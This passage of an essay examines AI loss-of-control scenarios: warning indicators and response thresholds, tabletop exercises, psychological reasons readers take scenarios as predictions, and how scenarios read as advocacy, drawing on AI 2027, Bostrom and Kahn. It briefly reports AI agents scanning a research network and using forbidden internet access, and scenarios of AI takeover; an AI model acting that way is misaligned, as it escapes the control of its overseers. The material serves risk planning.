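| Reviewers catch agents' mistakes in time to reverse them | Monthly report shows a backlog above 70 | An auditor from outside the team that runs the agents | Bring in the extra reviewers |
| Staff can run the grid by hand | A quarterly drill takes more than 30 minutes | The safety manager | Return routine control to staff until they pass a drill |
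| Neighbouring grids can send power for a restart | A yearly survey finds a second neighbour using the same AI system | The head of planning | Move from moderate to strict controls |

The threshold has to allow for delay. Suppose the backlog report is three months old and the backlog grows 20% a month. By the time the report shows 100, the real figure is 100 × 1.2³ ≈ 173, far above the 130 at which losses begin, so a threshold of 100 leaves no margin. The backlog also rises slightly after the extra reviewers arrive, so to stay below 130 the company has to act when the report shows about 73.

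The third indicator in the table separates scenario D from the others. It lets the director start with moderate controls and pay for strict ones only if D becomes more plausible. This plan will fail if training the staff takes two years and the neighbours switch systems in six months. He should therefore choose an indicator that appears early enough for him to finish the response, even if a later one would be more reliable.

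Leveson suggests having an independent group watch for warning signs, because project managers face pressure to explain them away. She wants managers to agree on the response beforehand for much the same reason. In May 2026, one OpenAI team saw a message board and forbidden internet access, which both fit the institute's list, but spotting them didn't lead to a stop. OpenAI's later rule, which makes pausing the default after a serious alert, comes much closer to a usable indicator.

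A fixed response also has a drawback, because most warnings of a rare event are false. Suppose 2% of years end in a loss, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those years and in 10% of the others. Only about 15% of the warnings would then come before a loss. A company could reasonably respond to each warning by pausing the system for a day, but it would be foolish to scrap the system each time. Choosing between those responses requires at least a rough idea of how likely a loss is, even if nobody assigned a probability to the original scenario.

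There is little evidence that assumption-based indicators prevent accidents. Leveson describes a trial by other researchers at a drinking water plant, where a related method produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 important enough to adopt. The trial shows that the method can find signs experienced people consider useful, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method makes water safer.

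### Rehearsing the response

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do. These exercises are a cheap way to find out whether anyone would follow an agreed response. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two that included elements of loss of control. Members of its working group suspected that policymakers knew little about the subject, and the institute reports that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge. The exercises also helped the institute draw up the seven indicators.

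That is useful for designing a list, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't describe any government or company changing its emergency plan as a result. Participants may learn a lot in an afternoon but return to an organisation where nobody has the authority to stop a model.

A developer could get better evidence by running an exercise twice. The first time, it might give staff an alert like the one OpenAI received on 27 June, about agents scanning its research network, and time how long they take to stop the test. If everyone waits for someone else to decide, the company can name in its plan a person with the power to stop a test. Some months later, it can repeat the exercise with a different alert and different staff. A faster stop would be decent evidence that the new plan works better, though staff who know they are in an exercise have no customers or deadlines to worry about.

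## Why possible outcomes are read as predictions

A scenario can help a developer plan for an emergency only if its readers understand what it claims. Readers often take scenarios for predictions, even when the authors tell them not to. Psychologists have found several reasons for this, some of which affect professional forecasters and doctors as well as students.

### Detail and imagination

In July 1982, for a study published the next year, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of them were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and this suspension would also happen. The geometric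 mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the probability of both can't be higher than the probability of the suspension alone. The forecasters put it more than three times as high. A sample of 245 students made the same mistake about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. They estimated a 2.2% probability for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

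Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. This makes the experiment more like ordinary reading. Someone who reads a long AI scenario has no one-line version of the same outcome to compare it with, so nothing prompts her to notice that the added details make it less probable.

The effect is stronger when the added detail looks like a cause. In another of the experiments, 58% of students thought a man picked from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the researchers said instead that a different man was over 55, the share who made the error fell to 29%. Critics need a causal chain to check a scenario link by link, but the same chain can make the scenario seem likelier than it is.

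The finding has held up only in part. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people two character sketches from the earlier research. Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Some people guessed on average that 10 in 100 women like her were bank tellers, while others guessed that 19 in 100 were both bank tellers and feminists. But for James, a rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family, the average guesses were 18 in 100 for "Republicans" and 15 in 100 for "Republicans and artists", so the error did not appear. The effect seems real but dependent on the material, and this replication did not test forecasts.

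Imagining an event can also make people think it more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. Carroll attributes the effect to availability, the tendency to judge events more likely when they come to mind easily.

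His second experiment gave a weaker result. Ninety-three students imagined either a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Similarly, someone who reads an AI scenario might become more worried about a catastrophe without changing their view of how fast AI will improve.

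### Splitting an outcome into named parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. If s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of H rather than its alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose the evidence that comes to mind for "a blackout" has a strength of 2, and the evidence for "no blackout" has a strength of 8. The grid company's director then puts the probability of a blackout at 2/10, or 20%. His estimate can change with the description even if the risk stays the same. If an analyst replaces "a blackout" with "a blackout from a cyberattack, a heatwave, a bad update or anything else", its strength might rise to 3.5, which raises his estimate to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If she instead lists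 ways staff could prevent a blackout, the strength of "no blackout" might rise to 12, which lowers his estimate to 2/14, or about 14%.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The others had a list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

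The longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they had overlooked, in which case their estimates could have improved. A second experiment is harder to excuse. Each of 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv judged one possible outcome for the same heart attack patient:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
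| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When medical students judged only two outcomes, survival in hospital and death in hospital, their averages added up to 99%. People therefore neglect possibilities that nobody has spelled out, rather than inflating the probability of whatever they are asked about.

This could affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a description of a patient with a fever and headache. When it listed only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students wanted a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also listed several causes more serious than sinusitis.

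If a set of scenarios describes eight ways to lose control of an AI system and none in which people keep control, readers may conclude that loss of control is likely just because the list is long. There may still be good reasons to describe only losses of control, as there are when engineers list only failures.

Listing the pathways to an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. Karmarkar (2022) notes that it generally does, but in later experiments people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every pathway to it. A director who sees eight pathways at 4.7% each may notice only that every number is small. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low estimates accounted for much of the result, so the average reader may not react that way.

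### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome. They built a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and ran it under about a dozen sets of assumptions. In the standard run, society carries on much as before, and industry and population collapse before 2100. In some other runs, people limit the growth of both, and the world reaches a stable state. The book warns that its graphs are not exact predictions for any particular year, and the researchers left the numbers off the vertical axes to discourage readers from treating them that way.

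Many readers remembered only the collapse. *Time* magazine opened its report on the project with cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and plague survivors farming the middle of Los Angeles freeways. Critics later said that the book had predicted the end of the world's oil by 1992. That date comes from a table with three figures for oil. Known reserves would last 31 years at constant use, 20 years if use grew by 3.9% a year, and 50 years if use grew at that rate and reserves were five times as large. If s is the number of years at constant use and r is the growth rate, the calculation is

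years = ln(1 + r × s) / r

which gives ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039 ≈ 20 for known reserves, and about 50 when s is 155. The critics took the lowest figure, added it to 1972 and left out both conditions.

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* had a better case against its main conclusion. The book says that if growth trends continue unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years, and the "most probable result" will be a sudden, uncontrollable decline. That is a conditional forecast, and it is fair to criticise it as one. The book presented a set of possibilities along with a strong opinion about where current trends led, so the opinion unsurprisingly got more attention.

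### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate researchers published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases in 2011. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it produces in 2100. It assumes a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its creators placed it near the top of the range of published no-policy scenarios.

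Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers, officials and journalists were presenting this pathway as "business as usual", the future to expect without further climate action. The pathway leads to nearly 5 degrees of warming by 2100, while Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies would lead to about 3. It would also require coal use to grow roughly fivefold by the end of the century. An official who took it for the expected future would overestimate the likely damage, and might credit a new policy with preventing emissions that would not have happened anyway.

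RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction had to use it to represent inaction. Its developers had also used the phrase "business as usual" in describing it. Readers could easily mistake "the pathway without climate policy" for "what happens without climate policy", although what happens also depends on population, technology and coal.

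Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later in 2020. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it remained useful for studying risks up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that fossil fuel emissions were likely to fall well below RCP8.5 in the coming decades. Their reply is more relevant to the claim about 2100, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020. RCP8.5 can still be useful for testing whether a dam or a city could cope with extreme warming, as long as nobody presents the result as a prediction.

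### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. In the memo, AI systems have replaced so many office workers that spending has collapsed, unemployment is above 10% and the American stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini states in the introduction that this is a scenario and not a prediction.

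American shares fell the next day. Payment, delivery and software companies did especially badly, including some that the memo named, and financial news outlets such as Bloomberg linked the falls to the memo. The timing and the companies affected make it plausible that the memo contributed.

But the Supreme Court had also struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and he announced new ones over the weekend. On the Monday, Anthropic promoted its AI tools for modernising programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. IBM, which earns money from the computers that run such programs, fell about 13%. Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks because they feared competition from AI. Nobody can observe how the market would have moved without the memo, so we don't know how much of the losses it caused.

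Even if the memo caused some of the selling, investors need not have believed it. Suppose a share is worth £100 normally and £40 in the future the memo describes. An investor who gives that future a 5% probability values the share at £97. If she raises that probability to 15% after reading the memo, she values the share at £91, about 6% less, though she still thinks the crash probably won't happen. Others may sell only because they expect her to. A price fall therefore can't show how many investors mistook the scenario for a prediction, although headlines that linked the memo to the sell-off gave the impression that it could.

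### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by contrast, was intended as a prediction, but many readers misread it as predicting a catastrophe in 2027. In the scenario's race ending, the AI system kills everyone in 2030. The year in the title is when AI systems overtake people, and the authors' median estimates for that were later than 2027.

In November 2025, after Daniel Kokotajlo said that events were moving more slowly than in the "AI 2027" scenario, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan complained that the project should change its name if its authors now expected 2030. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The forecast Kokotajlo and his colleagues had revised was about AI capabilities. Partly in response to such articles, AI Futures Project published a clarification of how the dates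 had changed.

Krishnan's complaint is partly fair. The authors put a year on the cover, dated each chapter and told most of the story as a single line of events. Those choices encourage readers to remember one date, even if the supporting documents give a range. The authors also said they were aiming for accuracy, so it was fair for people to check the year. They could have put their medians beside the title, or published an equally detailed version in which the same systems arrive in 2032.

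Without dates, no one could have graded the scenario. But when an author gives dates, some readers will repeat them without the uncertainty. The problem is smaller for explorative scenarios, where a date often serves only to make the story vivid.

### What might help

The most common remedy is a disclaimer, but the evidence that it works is poor. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining an election result, yet imagining it still affected their expectations. In related experiments, people who explained an event they knew to be hypothetical also came to think it more likely. *The Limits to Growth* and the Citrini memo both carried warnings and were still misread. However, these are cases in which the misreading became famous, and the disclaimers may have worked on readers who didn't write news coverage. A proper test would show two groups the same scenario, with a disclaimer for only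 one, and ask both how likely the outcome is. Authors should still include a disclaimer, if only so they can cite it when a newspaper misreports the claim.

Adding more scenarios doesn't reliably make people less confident. Phadnis and colleagues (2017) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two had tested confidence, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long‐range Investment Decisions* reports the team's own three field experiments, in which experts who used several scenarios became neither more nor less confident overall. They did come to favour an investment more if it was useful in a scenario they had considered, and less if it wasn't.

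Presenting opposite scenarios may make the problem worse. In the experiment in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts from an optimistic or pessimistic scenario, and some also saw its opposite. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original scenario and were more confident in them. This is a serious concern for any AI scenario with one good ending and one disastrous one. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on AI scenarios in security policy, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that decision-makers given several scenarios often fix on one, and that frightening scenarios can lead people to ignore probability altogether.

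Open-minded readers may have a different difficulty, which is that taking every scenario in a set seriously may lead them to overestimate the scenarios' combined probability. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the political scientist Philip Tetlock found a similar problem in his long study of expert forecasters. The more open-minded experts forecast better, but they could also get confused and give alternatives probabilities that added up to more than one.

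The case for giving scenarios equal detail is stronger. Doctors roughly halved their estimate for gastroenteritis when Redelmeier and colleagues named more alternatives, and the team advises doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. By the same reasoning, an author who spends 30 pages on an AI takeover should spend about as many on a future in which people keep control, with specific decisions and dates, instead of a paragraph saying that things might go well. That should reduce the advantage the takeover gets from being easier to picture. It may not make readers less confident, and equal page counts don't imply equal probabilities.

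An author could also ask readers to give a probability to every outcome, to make them consider the alternatives. Hu and Simmons (2023) tested this in ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Rating every possible outcome usually made people more overconfident, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They think the exercise reinforces what people already believe.

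Branch points show readers that events could go differently, but only from the branch onwards. *AI 2027* splits in October 2027, after its AI systems have overtaken its best human researchers. Readers see two possible endings but only one arrival date for those systems, so the branch does not correct anyone who takes that date as a prediction. An author who is unsure about timing should put a branch earlier, perhaps where AI progress either speeds up or stalls. It is untested whether an earlier branch would change how people read the scenario, and the study of opposite scenarios is a reason to try it on readers first.

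Stating the assumptions is necessary but doesn't ensure that anyone will use them. The coal use in RCP8.5 was public from the beginning. Tversky and Kahneman found that people reason better when they have to estimate the parts of a claim themselves. They varied the heart attack question and counted how many students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one:

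| How the researchers asked | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

An author could adapt this by asking readers, before the story begins, in how many of 100 futures AI systems automate AI research by a given date, and in how many of the 100 they both do that and escape human control. Readers would see that the second number can't be larger than the first. But the students were answering a simple question about health, and Chandrashekar and colleagues still found the error for Linda when they asked for numbers out of 100. Each of their participants saw only one of the questions, so counting probably helps most when people see the broad and detailed outcomes together.

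## When a scenario is read as advocacy

Readers who know that a scenario is not a prediction can still mistake it for advocacy. Some assume that an author who describes an outcome must want it, or that one who describes a danger is campaigning for a particular policy against it. The first assumption is usually unfair, but the second is harder to dismiss because an author can make a policy look good just by choosing which dangers to describe.

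### Herman Kahn and the charge of wanting war

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn discussed how a nuclear war might start, how to make one less likely, and what life would be like afterwards. One of his tables, headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", began at two million dead. He thought that with enough preparation most survivors could live normal and happy lives. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), James Newman, reviewing the book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" that explained how to plan the crime, get away with it and justify it.

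*In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) compares such critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. Kahn wrote that some people reasoned that a man who studies war must like war, and he likened this to suspecting every surgeon of being a repressed sadist. He added that the charge would be irrelevant even if true, since a sadist can still be a good surgeon. Likewise, whether Kahn enjoyed his subject has no bearing on whether a war could start in the way he described.

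Herman Kahn sometimes described something to argue against it. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* comes from his book *On Thermonuclear War*, where it automatically destroys the world if anyone attacks the United States. Edmund Levin explains in the Washington Examiner that Kahn thought massive retaliation, the official American strategy, was crazy. Kahn's point, according to Levin, was that the machine would be the ideal deterrent for anyone who really believed in that strategy. A reader who missed the irony would have taken the machine for a proposal.

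Kahn's manner made him easy to misread. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the book cold-minded and, to most readers, cold-blooded. Kahn defended this style by arguing that nobody expects a surgery textbook to caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor". William Lee Miller objected more carefully that the book was amoral rather than immoral. In an October 1961 letter headed *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn agreed that a technical approach is not enough for moral questions. He said he had left out moral revulsion because stressing it would have made his arguments less persuasive to the professionals he was writing for.

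As that remark suggests, Kahn was an advocate, but for policies he thought would prevent a war or reduce the deaths in one. He pushed for a huge civil defence programme, with underground factories and caverns where New Yorkers could shelter from an attack, and he wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A reviewer in The Harvard Crimson (1965) was fairer to him than Newman, and wrote that Kahn was not "advocating" or "justifying" mass murder but wished to avoid nuclear war while pursuing some version of the national interest.

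Kahn's claims were a better target for his critics than his motives, since nobody can settle whether he secretly liked war. His optimism about survivors is worth checking because it supported his shelter policy, which makes little sense if the survivors cannot live afterwards. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi checked it in her book about him and concluded that it was folly to play down the scientific uncertainties. Levin replies that Kahn always admitted the gaps in his analysis. People can settle at least part of that dispute by reading what Kahn wrote about radiation and food supplies.

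Readers could also use Herman Kahn's analysis against the policy of the US government, whose air force funded RAND. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes the critic Norman Podhoretz, who said that to convince a sceptic that the balance of terror offered no security, he would recommend Kahn's works far sooner than anything by the pacifists.

### Bostrom and worldwide surveillance

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, met a similar reaction when he wrote about surveillance. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret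 for long or collected all the glass, and even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed or abandoned.

Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

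Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might involve. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck. AI systems monitor the recordings from its cameras and microphones and pass anything suspicious to "freedom officers", who can send the police or a drone.

Journalists reported this as his proposal. Futurism wrote that he argues mass government surveillance will be necessary to stop a technology from destroying humanity. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, reported that he had "argued in favour of mass surveillance" in a talk, under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*.

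Bostrom's claim was conditional. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that people would have to weigh other considerations before drawing any definite policy conclusion. A simple formula shows how much he leaves open. Let p be the probability that the world is vulnerable in this way, L the loss, r the share of that loss that surveillance would prevent, and C the harm that surveillance itself would do. Surveillance is then worth having if

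p × r × L > C

In an invented example where the loss (L) is 100 and surveillance would prevent half of it, surveillance is worth having only if the probability of the loss (p) exceeds 20% when the harm from surveillance (C) is 10, or 80% when C is 40. If C is above 50, surveillance is never worth having. Bostrom argues mainly about how bad the loss would be and what could prevent it. Readers have to supply p and C, so two readers who accept everything in the paper could reach opposite conclusions about surveillance.

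The journalists still had some excuse. The first page of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* lists policy implications, one of which is that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The same list includes much milder measures for limited protection, such as background checks on staff in some biology laboratories, but these are less newsworthy. Bostrom also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance, partly because they are already well known, though he warns that this does not mean they are minor. One early reader, in an online discussion of the draft, recommended the paper but thought Bostrom should reconsider the panopticon passage before publishing it.

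In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tabarrok says it is hard to deny that Bostrom recommends the panopticon if preventing existential risk is the only value that counts, but accepts that Bostrom does not claim to support it all things considered. That reading seems right. It also explains the dispute, since people who summarise Bostrom's paper tend to leave out the condition that no other value counts.

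### Do the endings of AI 2027 recommend a policy?

Everyone dies in the race ending of *AI 2027* and people survive in the slowdown ending, so readers can reasonably take the scenario as an argument for slowing down. *AI 2027* denies that it is a recommendation, but it also says that the committee in the story ought to slow down.

These statements are consistent, because the authors can favour that choice without endorsing the company's and the government's later actions, which leave power with a small group. Anyone who treats the slowdown ending as the authors' plan therefore attributes to them policies they may reject.

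The two endings are nevertheless poor evidence that slowing down works. A committee can slow down or race on, and the result can be good or bad, which makes four combinations:

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| The committee slows down | The slowdown ending | No ending |
| The committee races on | No ending | The race ending |

*AI 2027* omits two possible endings. In one, the committee slows down and a Chinese system takes over instead. In the other, the committee races on and its researchers fix the problem in time. Without these endings, the decision and the result change together, so a reader may conclude that the decision determines the result. The reader at MIRI who thought the slowdown ending needed miracles would presumably find the ending in which the Chinese system takes over more realistic.

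The gaps are understandable because the authors did not write the second ending to test a policy. They make their case for a policy in their later recommendations.

### Scenarios that openly call for action

Some authors openly call for government action. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the workshop's scenarios and urge governments to start preparing immediately.

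They combined five rates of progress in AI, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations, and developed five scenarios:

- AI Stall, in which AI barely improves by 2030 but spreads widely.
- Precarious Precipice, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and could suddenly leap ahead.
- Hypercompetition, in which two or more companies or states control superintelligent systems.
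- Hyperpower, in which only one does.
- Rogue ASI, in which nobody can control a superintelligence.

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, compared with six of the 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme scenarios because these are more challenging and governments tend to neglect them. They think it highly unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence, at least if one arrives soon, but they included two scenarios in which someone does, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

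Their main argument for preparing is that even if advanced AI had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, a government would be irresponsible to have no plan. This is a convincing case for making plans, which are cheap, but a much weaker one for their recommendation that no one develop artificial general intelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. A measure that halves a 5% risk of a loss is worth having if it costs less than 2.5% of that loss. If the loss is a catastrophe, employing a few dozen planners easily meets that test. A worldwide restriction might meet it too, but somebody first has to estimate what people would give up.

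Readers can fairly say that Cass-Beggs and da Mota are campaigning, but it would be a mistake to reject their scenarios for that reason, much as Newman's readers might have rejected Kahn's account of how wars start.

### Do such scenarios distract from present harms?

Critics often say that stories about AI catastrophes serve AI companies and draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make both arguments in an *AI and Ethics* review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that almost none of the papers discussed the money, computer chips or political conditions that AI development depends on. They argue that companies promote talk of superhuman AI to raise their value, and that attention to distant dangers distracts from present ones, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable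 groups.

Bareis and colleagues also object to probabilities. They write that when an author claims a measure would reduce the chance of a disaster by a certain percentage, readers receive "an implicit imperative to take action". Readers may well react that way, but the figure does not justify the reaction. A measure that cuts a risk by five percentage points could still do more harm than good, as the surveillance Bostrom discusses might.

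The charge about corporate interests is plausible for some statements, since a company that warns that its product could overpower humanity is also advertising the product. But the same review gives a counterexample. The Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction from AI, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable for harm. The bill, which the governor rejected, would have added to those companies' costs. As with Kahn, showing who benefits from a warning does not show that the warning is false, but it does give readers a reason to look harder at what the author left out.

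The review also has selection problems. It used search terms such as "human extinction" and included only papers that focused on existential risk, so it was bound to find many extreme outcomes. Its finding about chips and money is more informative, because a paper on extinction could easily have discussed both. The search dates from September 2024, before *AI 2027* or the Canadian scenarios existed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do discuss access to chips and energy, competition policy, and whether states or companies own the leading systems.

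The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, which Bareis and colleagues did not test. In three survey experiments published in 2025, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout.

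This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about discrimination or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about two things at once, but a parliament may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and a research council has a fixed budget. Someone would have to compare hearings, bills and grants before and after catastrophe scenarios became prominent to find out whether the scenarios displace other work in these institutions.

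### Favouring a policy without recommending it

An author can favour a policy without mentioning it. Suppose a government is considering whether to require a licence to train powerful AI systems, and an analyst works out the loss in four scenarios. The figures in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Loss without licences | Loss with licences |
|---|---|---|
| A careless developer loses control of its agents | 100 | 30 |
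| Criminals copy a powerful model | 60 | 20 |
| Hospitals wait two years for a better diagnostic system | 0 | 50 |
| A minister refuses licences to companies that criticise him | 0 | 90 |

If she publishes only the first two scenarios, licences reduce the loss every time. If she publishes only the last two, they increase it every time. Each figure could be perfectly accurate, and neither version needs a recommendation. Only someone who sees all four knows that there is a difficult choice to make. (As the grid company's director found, even one added scenario can reverse a choice.)

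An analyst's values affect which losses she includes. If she counts deaths but not lost freedom, the minister's abuse of power may not appear. Her values also affect whose losses she includes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were writing about national security, so they concentrate on wars, attacks and the relative strength of states. None of their five scenarios centres on the police use of AI that worries Bareis and colleagues.

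The responses a scenario includes can also make it read as advocacy. A reader who thinks governments should have acted two years before the committee met will find no such ending in *AI 2027*. Finally, the analyst has to decide whether to show the downsides of intervening. An STPA analyst treats withdrawing a harmless update as a possible unsafe control action, but many scenarios include only cases in which somebody should have intervened and didn't, so readers may conclude that intervening has no downsides.

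In fairness, every risk analysis has to leave something out. Nobody could write up 30 combinations properly for a one-day workshop. Concentrating on neglected dangers can also be useful, provided that somebody has covered the rest. Bostrom could reasonably leave the case against surveillance to others, since people have been making it for generations. It is less clear that anyone has made the case against a worldwide restriction on advanced AI, which no one has ever tried.

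Authors should still be free to give their opinions, since someone who has spent months studying a danger may know better than most people what would prevent it. But readers should be able to tell where the scenario ends and the advice begins, so that they can get a second opinion on either.

### Four checks for a reader

A reader can test a scenario set for this kind of slant with four questions:

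1. Does the set include losses from too much control as well as too little?
2. Does the author say what the responses would cost?
3. Is the recommendation separate from the scenarios?
4. Would someone with other policy views accept the pathways?

**Too much control.** Cass-Beggs and da Mota do fairly well on the first question. They include tyranny by whoever controls a superintelligence, and the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. They also warn that a small faction could take over an international body that governs AI. But the restrictions themselves don't cause the harm in any of their five scenarios. They say that a version of Precarious Precipice in which governments deliberately hold AI below human level would be hard to maintain but could be highly prosperous. A companion scenario in which the restrictions fail, or governments use them against their critics, would make the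 set more balanced. *AI 2027* also partly passes, because power ends up with a few people even in the hopeful ending. It has no ending in which the AI system was safe and the slowdown was a mistake.

Each of the Canadian scenarios comes with a list of policy responses but not their drawbacks. One response to a rogue superintelligence is to shut down the internet and large parts of the world's digital infrastructure, perhaps for a long time. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that countries would need analogue backups, which acknowledges the damage without estimating it. A shutdown prompted by a false alarm would cause the same damage for no benefit. *AI 2027* does better because its plot includes the main drawback of slowing down, which is that a Chinese rival is close behind. Readers can see why the committee hesitates, but not how to weigh one danger against the other.

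**Separate recommendations.** *AI 2027* also does better on this question because its authors published their later recommendations separately. Cass-Beggs and da Mota state their assumptions and their reasons for choosing each scenario before they describe it, which many authors don't do, but they include a list of policy responses in every scenario. An official who wanted to test a different policy would have to replace those lists with her own, though she could do so without changing the stories.

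**Other policy views.** This is the most revealing question, and it works best if the reader asks an actual opponent. Someone who wants to develop AI as fast as possible might accept AI Stall, in which customers reward companies for making their systems reliable, but object to Rogue ASI, in which reckless companies outcompete cautious ones. Both could happen, since customers can stop using an unreliable chatbot but may be unable to respond after a superintelligence fails. But the claim that reckless companies win is an important part of the case for an international agreement, so it needs evidence. With *AI 2027*, the same person might accept the story up to the branch but deny that the AI system would turn against its developers, while the reader at MIRI might object to the hopeful ending.

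An opponent who rejects a step in the scenario has shown where to look for evidence. The objection doesn't show that the author is biased, because people who favor different policies often also hold different beliefs about the facts. If the opponent accepts every step but still opposes the recommendation, more evidence about the pathway is unlikely to change his mind, and he and the author should discuss the recommendation's drawbacks and their values instead.
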